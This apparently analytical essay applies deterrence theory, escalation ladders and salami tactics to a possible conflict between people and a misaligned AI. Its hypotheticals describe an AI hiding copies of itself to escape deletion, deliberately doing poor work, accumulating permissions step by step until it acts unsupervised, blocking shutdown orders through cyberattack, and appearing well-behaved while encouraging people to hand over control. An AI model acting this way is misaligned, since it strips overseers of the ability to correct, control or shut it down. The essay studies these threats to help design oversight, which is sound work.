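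A group of AIs with different goals might quarrel in the same way. Copies of one model that all wanted the same thing would quarrel much less, and a single AI would have no conscripts who could mutiny. It would still have to divert computing power and machines from other uses to the fight. But if the fight took 1% of its output each year and victory permanently raised that output by 10%, the gain from one year after victory would make up for ten years of fighting.

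Pressure could also come from a third party. The Netherlands gave up Indonesia partly because the United States threatened to cut off its postwar aid. To press an AI this way, somebody would have to control something it needed and be willing to withhold it for the sake of people elsewhere.

Without such pressure, much depends on how the value of winning compares with the harm people can keep doing. The table repeats the earlier calculation with different values for these two quantities.

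| Situation | Value of winning | Cost of each year of fighting | Attacker quits when its yearly chance of winning falls below |
|---|---|---|---|
| The war in the earlier sum | 20 | 5 | 25% |
| Winning matters ten times as much | 200 | 5 | 2.5% |
| The weak side can do only a tenth of the harm | 20 | 0.5 | 2.5% |
| Both | 200 | 0.5 | 0.25% |

The table does not include how much the weaker side cares. Determination matters because it keeps people fighting, which continues to hurt the attacker and deny it victory. If they can no longer hurt the attacker or deny it what it wants, the attacker loses nothing by fighting them and has no reason to stop, however determined they are.

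Guerrilla war also depends on the attacker showing some restraint, because fighters who hide in forests and mountains leave their families behind. In 1900, Boer commanders decided to fight on partly because they trusted the British to behave decently. As many as 28,000 Boer women and children then died in British camps. Russia finally defeated the mountain peoples of the Caucasus in 1859, after it cut down much of the forest that hid them. An AI that did not mind killing civilians and had no public to object could treat people worse than either empire did. It could also search for those in hiding with every camera and phone it controlled.

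While people are still the stronger side, an AI could benefit if they tired of fighting it. Suppose an AI expected to be deleted and hid copies of itself on thousands of ordinary computers. Like a guerrilla army, it could avoid defeat by surviving. Until they found the last copy, people would have to keep switching off computers that hospitals and businesses needed. The AI's survival would be at stake, while voters would mostly see the inconvenience, and after a few years they might well prefer to make a deal.

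## Facing an opponent who is stronger at every level of conflict

A determined defender can still lose if its opponent can escalate the conflict and come out ahead each time. In 1965 the American nuclear strategist Herman Kahn compared escalation to climbing a ladder with 44 rungs. The lowest is an "ostensible crisis", in which neither side takes the other's demands seriously, and the highest is "spasm war", in which a country fires its whole arsenal (The Harvard Crimson, 1965). According to Georgetown Security Studies Review (2022), Kahn meant the ladder as an aid to thinking about crises and did not expect every crisis to follow it.

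A side that is losing at one level of conflict has a reason to escalate to a higher one where it might do better. That reason disappears if its opponent has escalation dominance, which means being able to win, or lose less, at every level the conflict might reach.

### Reasoning down from the top

Suppose a strong country demands a border district from a weak one. The weak country can give in or escalate to the next level of conflict. Each time it escalates, the strong country can fight at the new level or drop its demand, which gives both a payoff of zero. The highest level is an all-out nuclear attack, after which neither side has any choices left. In this version, the strong country's defenses are so good that it would come out slightly ahead even then.

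| How the dispute ends | Weak country | Strong country |
|---|---|---|
| Weak country gives in at once | -10 | +10 |
| Weak country loses a border clash | -20 | +8 |
| Weak country loses a conventional war | -50 | +4 |
| All-out nuclear attack | -100 | +1 |

If the weak country lost a conventional war, launching a nuclear attack would only double its losses, so it would stop there. The strong country can predict this and is therefore willing to fight the conventional war. The weak country would then do better to stop at the border clash, where it loses 20 instead of 50. But the strong country would win the clash too. Carrying out a threat to escalate would therefore only increase the weak country's losses, so it does best to give in at once and lose only 10.

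Now suppose the strong country would also lose 100 in the nuclear attack. The result is the same, because the weak country still prefers losing 50 to losing 100 and so would never launch the attack on purpose.

### Jervis's reply

The political scientist Robert Jervis argued in the 1980s that escalation dominance matters little once each side can destroy the other. A state that expects to win a conventional war still has to worry that the war will escalate out of control.

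Suppose the conventional war in the example has a 10% chance of turning nuclear by accident. The strong country's expected payoff from fighting is then 0.9 × 4 − 0.1 × 100 = −6.4, which is worse than dropping the demand. Any risk above 4 / (4 + 100), or about 3.8%, makes fighting the worse choice. This shared risk lets the weak country escalate to conventional war expecting its opponent to back down, even though it is weaker at every level of conflict. A strong country that foresees this has no reason to make the demand.

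If Jervis is right, governments should hardly care who has more nuclear weapons. But *Nuclear balance and the initiation of nuclear crises* cites several studies which found that states have constantly tried to cancel out their rivals' advantages and to make their rivals' forces easier to destroy. Governments may be wasting their money, so these efforts alone don't show that superiority helps them.

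### Whether superiority wins crises

Kroenig found that states with nuclear superiority win more of their crises. He reasoned that a state with the larger arsenal expects to suffer less in a nuclear war and will therefore run a greater risk of one. His data covered 26 pairs of opponents in crises between 1946 and 2001. He entered each pair twice, once from each side, and controlled for differences in conventional strength, second-strike capability and what was at stake.

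Higgins, Huff and Strezhnev (2013) reran Kroenig's analysis in *Survivability not Superiority*. The original result had a p-value of 0.003, meaning an association this strong would appear by chance about three times in 1,000 if superiority made no difference. But a coding error had sorted the data into 17 groups instead of 26. Fixing it raised the p-value to 0.039, and a better correction for the small sample raised it to 0.072, just above the customary cutoff of 0.05. The corrected results are weaker evidence for Kroenig's claim, but they don't show that superiority is useless.

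Higgins and colleagues also objected to some of the cases. The data included France as a nuclear power in the Berlin crisis of 1961, with an arsenal of zero. Leaving out Britain and France, both American allies, made the result statistically insignificant. A second-strike capability did predict success consistently, although the three critics warned against drawing strong conclusions from so few crises.

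In an H-Diplo/ISSF roundtable, Charles Glaser raised a more basic objection to Kroenig's later book. Kroenig compares how many cities and people each side would lose, but Glaser thinks this does not answer the older argument that superiority means little when both societies face destruction. There may also be no single pattern that holds across all crises. *How to Think About Nuclear Crises* (2019) argues that different crises follow different logics, which would explain why the statistical results change so much with the choice of cases.

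The finding about second-strike capability is more useful to a weaker party, which may be able to protect a small arsenal even if it could never build the larger one.

### Pakistan's attempt to add a rung

*Dangerous Thresholds*, a RAND study of escalation written for the US Air Force, describes the dilemma of a state that has no proportionate response to an attack. Such a state must either leave the attack unanswered or respond so violently that it may make things worse for itself.

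Pakistan faced this problem with India, whose army is about twice as large. After gunmen attacked India's parliament in 2001, the Indian army took weeks to mobilize. Its planners later developed a concept called Cold Start, in which troops would quickly seize a little Pakistani territory and stop before the war turned nuclear. A Pakistani threat to destroy Delhi over a strip of desert would have been hard to believe. In 2011 Pakistan tested the Nasr, a missile with a range of about 60 kilometers that could deliver a small nuclear weapon against Indian troops on Pakistani soil.

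Such weapons might not stop an invasion, because tanks that spread out are hard to destroy even with nuclear weapons. They probably deter more by making a small war more dangerous than by being able to stop an invasion. Pakistan would have to keep them near the front, where it could lose them early, so its commanders would feel pressure to fire them. That also makes an accidental nuclear war more likely, which would be a disaster for Pakistan too.

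India's published doctrine threatens massive retaliation for any nuclear attack on its forces, wherever they are. If Pakistan believed this, it would expect even a small nuclear strike on the battlefield to lead to all-out nuclear war. But carrying out the threat would require India to kill millions of people over the loss of some tanks, and Pakistan is betting that it wouldn't.

India has never carried out Cold Start, though it may have had reasons other than the Nasr for holding back. In May 2025, after gunmen killed 26 people in Indian-controlled Kashmir, India attacked Pakistan with missiles and aircraft instead of tanks and eventually hit several air bases. The Nasr did not prevent this attack, which never put Indian troops within its range. Pakistan fought back with conventional weapons, and the two sides agreed to a ceasefire after four days.

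### Iran in 2025 and 2026

Iran had no nuclear weapons, so it relied on missiles, on allied groups such as Hezbollah in Lebanon, and on its ability to close the Strait of Hormuz, which carries a fifth of the world's oil trade. According to Asia Times, Iran had threatened for decades to close the strait but had never fully done so.

None of this stopped Israel from attacking in June 2025, or the United States from bombing Iranian nuclear sites. Iran's retaliation was limited and the fighting ended after 12 days. On 28 February 2026 the United States and Israel attacked again and killed the supreme leader, Ali Khamenei. *Iran and the new Persian Gulf equilibrium* (Juneau, 2026) concludes that Iran's network of allies had failed to deter them. Iran's threat to close the Strait of Hormuz had failed too. The attackers may have doubted that Iran would close a strait it needed for its own oil exports,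 and Iran's restraint in 2025 probably encouraged that doubt.

This time Iran escalated quickly. According to CSIS's *Iran's War Strategy*, written in the third week of the war, Iran hit nine countries in less than 24 hours and had drawn in 14 by 5 March. It moved from military sites to airports and hotels, then to oil and gas facilities, and effectively closed the strait. Sometimes it retaliated in kind, as when it struck a desalination plant in Bahrain a day after accusing the United States of hitting one in Iran. The United States also escalated, bombing Iran's main oil export terminal on Kharg Island.

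Iran was weaker than the United States in almost every kind of fighting, but it had found a way to hurt the United States that Washington could not easily avoid. *Dangerous Thresholds* had similarly concluded from earlier wars that greater strength rarely produced escalation dominance over a committed opponent, and that those who did achieve dominance usually exploited a particular weakness in the other side. In TRT World's *Iran War*, the political scientist Robert Pape argued that American and Israeli tactical superiority had not forced Iran to capitulate. CSIS's *Iran’s Strait of Hormuz Gambit and the Limits of U.S. Military Power* adds that Iranian leaders thought they could endure the pressure longer, because the war was existential for them and most Americans wanted to forget it.

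The costs did win Iran some sanctions relief. An agreement on 17 June required it to dilute its highly enriched uranium but let it sell oil freely at once, which AP's *US and Iran sign initial deal to end war, ease sanctions* (2026) called a major American concession. The deal collapsed in July, after Iran attacked commercial ships and the United States responded with air strikes and a renewed naval blockade. By September the United States was matching Iran at the same level of conflict. *Iranian Oil Tankers In The Cross Hairs Of New U.S. Campaign* (Altman, 2026) reported that American forces had hit at least two Iranian tankers under a "tanker-for-a-tanker" policy. In *No, Iran is not winning*, the former American official Brett McGurk disputes the common view that Iran won and argues that it is now losing its leverage.

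On 12 November President Trump declared that the United States no longer needed a deal with Iran. *Trump says no Iran deal* (Croucher, 2026) also quotes Vice President Vance as saying "the reason we lost is the war", days after the Republicans lost control of Congress. As of 3 December the contest was mostly over shipping. CBS News' *Iran claims more tankers hitting sea mines in Strait of Hormuz* reported Iran's claim that another tanker had hit a mine, while the American military said its blockade had turned away 163 ships. Trump boasted that the United States was doing this "without even using major force". Neither the United States nor Israel had used nuclear weapons, though Iran's Houthi allies had widened the fighting in Yemen and Saudi Arabia.

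Iran could do real harm, but its enemies discovered this only after they had attacked. Iran then used this ability to bargain, though it suffered terrible losses. People who relied on an untested threat to deter an AI might not survive long enough to bargain.

### A ladder for people and AI

No one has fought a conflict of this kind, so the judgments in the table are rough.

| Rung | What people could do | What the AI could do | Who leads now | What would change that |
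|---|---|---|---|---|
| Contract dispute | Change the terms on which it works | Bargain, or work badly on purpose | People | AI that owns property or has legal rights |
| Withdrawal of service | Suspend it and use another system | Stop doing work that people rely on | People, where they have a substitute | Hospitals and banks that cannot run without it |
| Cyberattack | Isolate networks, delete copies | Disable systems, copy itself elsewhere | Unclear | AI that finds and repairs software flaws faster than defenders can |
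| Physical force | Cut the power, seize or bomb datacenters | Use robots, hijacked weapons or human helpers | People, by a wide margin | Large numbers of robots and autonomous weapons |

People can most easily demonstrate their lead in physical force. CSIS reports that Iran hit data centers in the Gulf while under heavy bombardment. At the level of cyberattacks, people would rely on other AI systems for much of their defense, so their position would depend on whether those systems stayed loyal.

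An AI would therefore want to keep a conflict below the level of physical force, and people would want to be able to threaten physical force. But Kahn's ladder can mislead here, because the side that loses at one level of a real conflict may be unable to escalate to higher ones. *Emerging Technologies and the Future of Strategic Stability* warns that a cyberattack could cut nuclear forces off from the leaders who command them. An AI that won the cyber conflict might similarly block the order to bomb its datacenters. People could then lose the war despite having far more soldiers and weapons.

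The two sides might also disagree about which acts escalate a conflict. *Dangerous Thresholds* calls it inadvertent escalation when one side does something it considers routine and the other sees it as a serious step up. Engineers who suspended an AI for maintenance might alarm it if it mistook this for the start of a permanent shutdown. *Dangerous Thresholds* recommends telling an opponent in advance which acts would count as serious escalation, as the United States did when it warned Saddam Hussein against using chemical weapons in the Gulf War.

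### When one side climbs faster

Suppose governments need 12 hours to agree on each step up the escalation ladder, and physical force is the fourth step. They would reach it after 48 hours. An AI could finish copying itself beyond their reach in 10 hours, before they had agreed on the first step. Their lead in physical force would not help them prevent this, even if the AI had done nothing to reduce it.

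People could skip the lower rungs, but even one decision would take too long in this example. If they authorized the steps in advance and cut each delay to an hour, they could reach physical force in four hours, but they would make more mistakes. *Emerging Technologies and the Future of Strategic Stability* recounts that during the Cuban missile crisis, a bear at a military base near Duluth, Minnesota, set off intruder alarms across the region. At an airfield in Wisconsin, the wrong alarm went off, signaling that war had begun, and an officer realized the mistake before nuclear-armed interceptors took off. A faster procedure might not have left time to catch the mistake.

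### What has to hold at the top

An AI that was stronger at every lower level of conflict could still be deterred by the risk of escalation to the highest level, but only if it would lose heavily there. If it would gain 4 by winning a cyber conflict and lose 100 at the highest level, a risk of escalation above 3.8% would deter it, as it did the strong country. Backups that cut the loss to 4 would raise that threshold to 50%, as would increasing the gain to 100 while the loss stayed at 100.

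The means of inflicting that loss must also survive defeat at lower levels of conflict. Suppose there is a 20% chance that a cyber conflict would drive people to try to use their most destructive weapons, but only a 10% chance that those weapons would still work by then. The AI faces a 2% risk, which is too low to deter it even if it would lose 100. If people could raise the chance that the weapons still worked to 20%, the risk would be 4%, and the AI would do better to leave people alone.

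## Stopping gains made in small steps

The risk of escalation protects people only against acts that could lead to escalation. An AI that would never attack a power grid might still take over a few servers, because it could be fairly sure that nobody would bomb a datacenter in response. If it did this often enough, it could gain as much as it would have by attacking.

### The stability–instability paradox

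The strategist Glenn Snyder described a similar problem between nuclear states in 1965. If each side can destroy the other, neither will start a nuclear war over something small, so both can start smaller fights with less fear of the consequences. Strategists call this the stability–instability paradox. NATO governments worried that the Soviet Union might reason this way and seize part of Western Europe. Schram notes that both Cold War alliances spent enormous sums every year preparing for a conventional attack.

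According to *No paradox here?* (Bailo and Goldsmith, 2021), Jervis doubted that the paradox would make small wars more likely, again because such wars might get out of control.

Kapur (2005), in *India and Pakistan's Unstable Peace*, argues that the paradox does not explain conflict in South Asia. If conventional wars there were unlikely to turn nuclear, India should have been the more aggressive side, because its conventional forces are much stronger. But Pakistan repeatedly sent soldiers or militants into Indian-controlled territory, while India refused to strike back across the border. Kapur argues that a full-scale war might well have turned nuclear, and that this danger protected Pakistan from a full-scale response.

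India might let a small seizure by Pakistan stand if only a full-scale war could reverse it. As in the previous section's example, a 10% risk of nuclear war could outweigh a small prize even though a 1% risk would not. The seizure itself must carry much less risk than a full-scale war would, or Pakistan would not attempt it.

If Snyder is right, making nuclear war less likely would encourage small attacks, but if Kapur is right, it would discourage small attacks by the weaker side.

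But motives are hard to establish. In 1999 Pakistani troops crossed into the Kargil district of Indian-controlled Kashmir, and India fought them without crossing the Line of Control that divides the region. Bailo and Goldsmith quote the Indian army chief, V. P. Malik, who said India held back mainly because it needed international support. The political scientist Šumit Ganguly thought fear of Pakistan's nuclear weapons explained this restraint better.

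### What the statistics show

Rauchhaus (2009), in *Evaluating the Nuclear Peace Hypothesis*, found that war was far less likely when both states in a pair had nuclear weapons, but that such states took more risks in smaller disputes. Both results fit the stability-instability paradox. But Bell and Miller (2015), in *Questioning the Effect of Nuclear Weapons on Conflict*, pointed out that earlier estimates implied nuclear pairs were about 2.7 million times less likely to fight a war. Using different methods, they found no significant effect on wars or smaller conflicts.

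The data can hardly support so large a figure. Bailo and Goldsmith count only 1,115 pair-years (one pair of states observed for one year) from 1954 to 2010 in which both states had nuclear weapons. If each pair had a one-in-1,000 chance of war each year, we would expect about one war in that many pair-years, with a one-in-three chance of none. The Kargil conflict passed the usual threshold for a war, 1,000 battle deaths.

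Bailo and Goldsmith also object to comparing nuclear rivals with every other pair of states, since many pairs, such as Tanzania and Turkey, had little reason to fight. They built an artificial India–Pakistan pair from a weighted mix of other hostile pairs with a similar history of conflict, then compared it with the real one after 1990, when they judge that Pakistan became a nuclear power. The real pair fought more than the artificial one. They found no support for the paradox when they applied the same method to China and India or to North Korea and the United States, although the North Korean data covered only a few years.

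Some violence between nuclear-armed states may go uncounted because it is indirect. *Shadow Wars in the Shadow of the Bomb* (Atwell and Logan, 2026) found that pairs of nuclear-armed states were significantly more likely to engage in indirect conflict, which many earlier studies had overlooked. An AI could also act indirectly, through human helpers or other AI systems.

### India and Pakistan in May 2025

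In the four-day conflict of May 2025, India first struck what it called militant camps, some of them in Pakistan's Punjab heartland. Pakistan had denied any part in the killings that prompted the strikes. India later hit air bases, including one near the headquarters that manages Pakistan's nuclear weapons.

India now looks less restrained than Kapur described it in 2005. The Nautilus Institute's *Escalation Dynamics Under the Nuclear Shadow* credits nuclear deterrence with helping to prevent full-scale war since 1998, but finds that India raised the intensity in each of the last three crises. In 2016 its soldiers raided just across the Line of Control. In 2019 its aircraft bombed a site in Pakistan proper, and in 2025 it attacked air bases. Each time, India could be somewhat reassured because Pakistan had not used nuclear weapons in the previous crisis.

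Snyder's logic fits India's growing boldness, while Kapur's fits its decision to keep its army at home. The two are compatible if Indian leaders thought air strikes were fairly safe but an invasion was not.

### Salami tactics and the fait accompli

Salami tactics are a way of making a large gain in steps, each too small to trigger the threatened response. Schelling gives the example of a child who is told not to go into the water. The child sits on the bank with bare feet in the water, then stands up, then wades a little, and the parent never finds the right moment to object.

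A state can also take what it wants in one move, as a *fait accompli*. In a 2017 article, the political scientist Dan Altman counted 112 seizures of territory since 1918, against only 13 cases in which a public threat persuaded another state to hand territory over. The comparison leaves out private threats, but the gap is large. It also suggests that Sechser's records of compellent threats omit many of the gains states make, because a state that takes something has no need to demand it.

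According to New Books Network's summary of Altman's 2026 book *Taking Territory*, his data now cover 175 attempts at conquest up to 2024. Large conquests have become rarer since 1945, but states still seize small areas in the hope of avoiding war. These seizures often lead to war anyway, and miscalculated ones have started many of the wars since 1945.

A *fait accompli* can be large. The Strategic Studies Institute's *Defining and Deterring Faits Accomplis* uses Russia's 2014 seizure of Crimea as its main example. Ukraine lost 10,000 square miles, two million citizens and most of its navy, with only one Ukrainian casualty. Because so little fighting took place, there was no obvious point at which an outside power would have felt compelled to join in.

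### How slicing gets around a threat

Suppose people control 100 units of computing power and threaten war if an AI takes more than 10% of what they have at one time. The AI takes 5% of what remains, twenty times. People are left with

100 × 0.95²⁰ ≈ 36

The humans have now lost 64 units without the threat ever applying. If they expected to lose 20 units in a war, they would have fought to keep all 64, but each step put only 5 or fewer at stake. They would do better to fight over the first slice if they knew that 19 more would follow, but the AI can present every slice as the last. By the time they see the pattern, they may also have lost the computing power they needed to fight.

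People could draw a **bright line** by treating any loss as a reason for war. No step would then be too small to count, but a threat of war over one server is hard to believe, and an innocent mistake could trigger one. In slides for NSI (2018), Altman warned that a clear declaratory policy is "no panacea" and argued that tripwires are often the best tool against a *fait accompli*. He added that placing a tripwire can provoke an opponent, and that deploying American troops as one may not be worth the risk everywhere.

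People could set a **cumulative limit** by measuring losses from a fixed starting point and responding once the total passes 10%. In the example, the AI could take two slices, which would leave 90.25 units, but a third would leave about 86 and trigger the response. People could still lose almost a tenth of what they started with. They would also need to keep a reliable record of the starting point and avoid treating each new position as normal.

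**Smaller, graded penalties.** A penalty of 6 makes a slice worth 5 unprofitable for the AI, and people are more likely to impose it than to start a war. If they detect only half the slices, the penalty has to exceed 10. But a stronger opponent may do better in an exchange of small blows, which is one reason France planned only a single nuclear warning. An AI that valued the slice at 15 would also accept the penalty and continue.

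People could be deliberately vague about how far the AI can go before they respond, so that it cannot stop just short of that point. But each time it takes a small step and nothing happens, it has more reason to think they will never respond. Suppose it starts out thinking there is an even chance that people are bluffing, and that if they are not, each step has a 10% chance of provoking them. After ten steps with no response, it would put the chance that they are bluffing at about 74%.

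| Slices taken without a response | Chance that people are not bluffing | Risk from the next slice |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50% | 5.0% |
| 5 | 37% | 3.7% |
| 10 | 26% | 2.6% |
| 19 | 12% | 1.2% |

Each time people let the AI make a small gain without responding, their threat becomes less credible. They could restore its credibility by responding to one of these gains, but the AI would then know roughly how much it could take before they responded.

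Combining a cumulative limit with graded penalties seems the most promising approach, because people could bear the consequences of enforcing it and would not have to treat a trivial loss as a catastrophe. It would work only while they could detect what they were losing.

### Lines that both sides recognize

Some limits are harder to erode in small steps than others. If several people each have to name a number above zero, and win a prize only if they all choose the same one, most will say "1". Schelling called such a choice a focal point, which people settle on without discussion because each expects the others to see it too. He thought limits in war work the same way. A river or a shoreline makes a good boundary because everyone notices when an army crosses it, whereas if the line runs across open country, the two sides can argue over the next hundred meters. For the same reason, "no nuclear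 weapons" is a stronger limit than "only small nuclear weapons".

Goldstein worries that people and AIs would lack such limits. An AI may have no territory or cities. If so, people could not offer to spare AI cities in return for AIs sparing theirs. There may also be no AI civilians, since any AI system might be able to fight. Some datacenters are inside human cities, so even a limited attack on them would be hard to separate from an attack on people.

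He illustrates the danger with a game in which each side gets 0.4 if both limit a war and 0.1 if neither does. A side that fights without limits against a restrained opponent gets 0.3, and the opponent gets nothing. A side therefore has reason to show restraint only if it thinks its opponent is more than 50% likely to do the same. Shared focal points help create that confidence, and without them both sides may drift into total war even though neither wants it.

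Goldstein suggests creating clear boundaries artificially. People could give AIs a territory of their own, perhaps Antarctica, or keep civilian and military AIs clearly apart. He also borrows an idea from the physicist Leo Szilard, who in 1955 proposed publishing "price lists". Each human city might be paired with a computing cluster that people would destroy if an AI destroyed the city. This threat would do little to deter an AI that kept its backups elsewhere.

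His worry applies more to limits on a war than to the lines a deterrent needs. An AI trained on human writing should be good at predicting what people will regard as a serious step, even if it has no cities of its own. It may lack a reason to respect the line, but a threat is supposed to supply that reason.

The more practical problem is finding lines that people can see an AI cross. One unauthorized copy outside a company's servers is clearly different from none, but an AI's level of ability is much harder to use as a line. According to an article by West Point's Modern War Institute, weather aircraft fitted with paper filters picked up radioactive traces of the first Soviet atomic test, but there will probably be no equivalent way to detect the arrival of superintelligence.

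### When an AI takes the slices

An AI that manages a company's software could ask to read the security logs, then to repair the faults it finds, then to approve urgent repairs while the engineers are asleep. Each request might be sensible, but after a year the AI could be changing the company's systems without anyone else's approval and keeping the only record of its changes.

If the AI planned this, people could in principle deter it. The company might announce that it will withdraw every permission granted since a fixed date, including the harmless ones, if anyone finds an AI concealing the purpose of its requests. The AI would then risk all those gains with each new step. For the threat to be believable, the company would need to be able to operate without the AI having those permissions. It would also have to leave honest systems alone.

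The stability–instability paradox suggests that people's most destructive threats probably wouldn't deter an AI from making small gains, since people would be unlikely to set off an electromagnetic pulse over access to some logs. Kapur's argument also implies that fear of a wider conflict could make people tolerate small seizures even by an AI that was still weaker than they were.

### When people hand the slices over

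*Gradual Disempowerment*, a 2025 paper by Jan Kulveit and coauthors, describes how people could lose control without any AI trying to take it. Governments and companies serve people partly because they need them as workers, taxpayers, customers and soldiers. As AI takes over these roles, institutions have less need to respond to what people want. Losses in one area can also spread to others. For example, companies that no longer depend on workers may use their wealth to influence governments, and the resulting laws may speed up automation.

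People could lose as much this way as in the earlier example. If they gave up 5% of their remaining influence every year, they would have about 36% of their original influence after 20 years. But no attacker would be weighing the gain against the threatened harm, and there would be no theft to punish, because people would have agreed to every step.

Humans might agree to each step because it benefits whoever takes it. Suppose 100 companies can each gain 2 by handing their management to AI, and each handover causes a total loss of 5 in influence, shared equally among the companies. A company that hands over gains 2 and loses only 0.05 from its own decision, so it goes ahead. If all 100 do so, each gains 2 and loses 5. Threatening the AI would not change these incentives. A tax on handovers or an agreement among the companies could, but each company would have a reason to evade it.

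A misaligned AI might not need to take any power if it expected people to hand over control within a few years. It could behave perfectly and encourage the handover by giving good advice about efficiency. Deterrence would appear to be working because the AI had crossed no red lines, even though people were losing the means to enforce them.

### Measuring what has gone

People need to compare their position with a fixed date, because yearly reports of a 5% loss would look much the same even as the losses added up. Kulveit and coauthors propose tracking AI's share of the economy separately from the shares of labor and capital. Governments could also record the share of their tax revenue that comes from human work, and companies could count the decisions that a person still has the authority and knowledge to reverse.

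To stop an AI by cutting its power, people must first notice a problem and agree on a response. The chances of completing each step multiply, so measuring them separately can hide a combined loss. If each chance fell from 100% to 80%, each decline might look tolerable, but the chance of completing all three steps would be only about 51%.

Permissions that expire would force people to periodically review everything an AI is allowed to do. If an AI's access to the logs ended every December, somebody would have to decide whether to renew it, ideally using a list of the AI's other permissions. But people often click through renewals without reading them, so someone would need to be responsible for the list and have the power to refuse renewal.

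The most direct test of dependence on an AI is to take a function back from it for a while. A hospital could run without its AI for one day a month and record how many patients it treated. If it treated 90% of its usual number in the first year and 50% five years later, its managers would know how dependent it had become, even if no single year's change had seemed alarming. But the hospital would treat fewer patients on those days, which would give its managers a good reason to end the tests.

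## Choosing what to reveal and what to hide

A record of how well a hospital copes without its AI would help its managers, but it would also help the AI work out when people had become too dependent on it to switch it off. Revealing a deterrent also has both a benefit and a risk. A weapon kept secret, as the Soviet Union's Perimeter system was, deters nobody, but an opponent that knows exactly where a weapon is and how it works can try to disable it.

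Opacity means deliberately leaving an opponent unsure what capabilities a defender has or when it would use them. A defender can be opaque about some things and open about others.

| What the defender hides | What it may gain | What it risks |
|---|---|---|
| Whether the weapons exist | It avoids sanctions and political trouble | The attacker may not believe in them |
| How many there are | The attacker cannot tell whether its defenses are good enough | The attacker may guess too low |
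| Where they are | The attacker cannot easily destroy them first | Very little, if the attacker knows they exist |
| When it would use them | The attacker cannot safely go right up to the line | The attacker may cross the line by mistake |

### Israel's open secret

In early 1960, American diplomats flying over the Negev desert in an Israeli helicopter noticed the Dimona nuclear complex under construction. When they asked what it was, their escort said it was a textile factory. CNN's *60 years of denial about Israel’s nuclear weapons program* (2026) reports that Israeli officials still mention textile factories when they want to hint at the bomb.

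Israel has never confirmed or denied that it has nuclear weapons, and its official position is that it will not be the first to "introduce" them to the Middle East. Few people take this to mean that it has none. According to The Jerusalem Post's *Israel's nuclear arsenal in focus amid questions over Dimona construction*, researchers at the Federation of American Scientists estimate that Israel has 90 warheads. Arms Control Wonk's *Israel’s bomb* reports that Prime Minister Ehud Olmert in effect confirmed the arsenal in 2006.

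Israel's enemies believe it has nuclear weapons anyway, so its silence probably weakens deterrence very little. The benefits of silence are diplomatic. Under a reported 1969 understanding between President Richard Nixon and Prime Minister Golda Meir, American governments would not publicly challenge Israel's policy as long as Israel stayed quiet. An open admission might bring sanctions or arms embargoes, and Kroenig told CNN that it might also increase the pressure on other countries in the region to follow suit.

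However, a government that does not admit to having weapons cannot easily announce what would make it use them. Joaquin Castro, a Democratic congressman, complained that the United States was fighting a war alongside Israel without knowing Israel's red line. An essay from the BESA Center (2026), an Israeli think tank, argues that Israel should move toward "selective nuclear disclosure" to deter Iran and its allies.

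It is hard to say how much Israel's nuclear arsenal has deterred its enemies. The National's *Ageing reactor, six submarines and 50 missiles* (2026) includes a photograph of a kindergarten in Dimona damaged by an Iranian missile strike. Opacity may not be why Iran attacked, since India and Pakistan both declare their nuclear weapons and still attacked each other in 2025. Iran may have judged that Israel would not answer conventional missiles with nuclear ones.

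### France's missing number

France has always admitted to having nuclear weapons, but in March 2026 it stopped publishing how many. Macron said this would put an end to speculation, which seems unlikely. CSIS interprets the change as an attempt to make adversaries more fearful and less certain, and compares it to a British decision in 2021.

Fayet (2026), in *La dissuasion nucléaire française à l’épreuve d’un nouvel ordre européen*, sees both benefits and drawbacks in the decision. It may leave adversaries in more doubt and give France more room in arms control talks. But France has invited criticism from supporters of disarmament and given up a kind of moral superiority over more secretive states.

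Hiding the number of warheads may bring France little military gain. *France to Increase Nuclear Force and European Nuclear Cooperation* (Flatoff, 2026) gives an independent estimate of about 290, so an adversary only has to guess how many France has added since. Even if an adversary could stop 95% of those 290 warheads, about 15 would get through, and few attackers would accept that.

France also hides where its weapons are and leaves unclear when it would use them. Macron gave his speech in front of a missile submarine, *Le Téméraire*, which he said would put to sea within days and disappear. He also said that France had deliberately never defined its vital interests precisely, and that a rigid guarantee to its allies would reduce its adversaries' uncertainty. Fayet notes that Macron dropped the usual statement that France would target an enemy's "centers of power".

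### Iraq's missing weapons

Iraq under Saddam Hussein used chemical weapons against Iran in the 1980s. After losing the Gulf War in 1991, it secretly destroyed much of what it had left and kept no records that could later prove it had done so. In December 2002 Iraq declared that it had no such weapons. The United States and Britain did not believe this, invaded in March 2003, and found no stockpiles.

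After his capture, Saddam told an American interrogator that he had worried about showing Iran how weak Iraq was. If so, he needed Iran to doubt the same denials he needed the United States to believe. The political scientist Målfrid Braut-Hegghammer gives bluffing a smaller role. In her account, Iraqi leaders feared that admitting past deception would bring more punishment, and they struggled to make their officials cooperate with inspectors.

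Nobody knows whether the doubts deterred Iran, which may not have planned to attack. They clearly did not deter the United States. The basic condition counts a feared weapon only as a cost to the attacker, but removing Iraq's supposed weapons was also a large part of the stated reason for the war. (Historians still argue about whether the United States would have invaded anyway.)

Suppose an invasion costs the attacker 30 whatever it finds. If the weapons exist, they will do it 50 of harm during the war, but leaving them alone will lead to 200 of harm later. With *b* as the attacker's belief that they exist, the invasion is worth

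−30 + *b* × (200 − 50)

An attacker that is sure there are no weapons does not invade. It invades if it thinks the probability of weapons is above 20%, and the higher that probability, the more it wants to invade. Iraq would have been safer if the Americans had thought it harmless, or if it had had a weapon that could do them more than 200 units of harm during the war.

A secret device for shutting down an AI could have the same effect. If the AI suspected that people were building one, and thought it could destroy the device easily now but not later, it would have a reason to attack.

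### What an empty search does to a threat

Suppose now that the attacker wants only a prize worth 150, and fears a hidden response that would do it 1,000 in damage. It will hold back if it thinks the chance that the response is real is above 15%. At 20%, it expects to lose 200, which is more than the prize is worth. If better intelligence lowers its estimate to 5%, it expects to lose only 50 and attacks.

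The intelligence does not have to be very good to cross that threshold. Suppose the attacker starts with a 20% belief, searches for the weapon and finds nothing.

| Chance that the search would find a real weapon | Belief after finding nothing | Expected loss from attacking |
|---|---|---|
| No search | 20% | 200 |
| 30% | 14.9% | 149 |
| 50% | 11.1% | 111 |
| 79% | 5% | 50 |
| 95% | 1.2% | 12 |

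If a search finds no weapon, that is enough to make the attack worthwhile, even if the search would miss a real weapon 70% of the time. The attacker may be wrong and suffer terribly, but the deterrent has still failed. Hiding the weapon better does not solve this, because the attacker can't tell a perfectly hidden weapon from no weapon at all.

The defender does better to prove that the weapon exists and hide only its location, as France does with its submarines. An attacker that has seen a submarine in port knows it exists, so failing to find it at sea is not reassuring.

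### Secrets an AI could work out

A superior AI could search through more records than a spy agency could handle. It might compare purchase orders, electricity use and staff travel across thousands of organizations and notice that something was missing from the official account. The Danish journalists who traced Perimeter's upgrade did something similar on a small scale with Russian procurement records.

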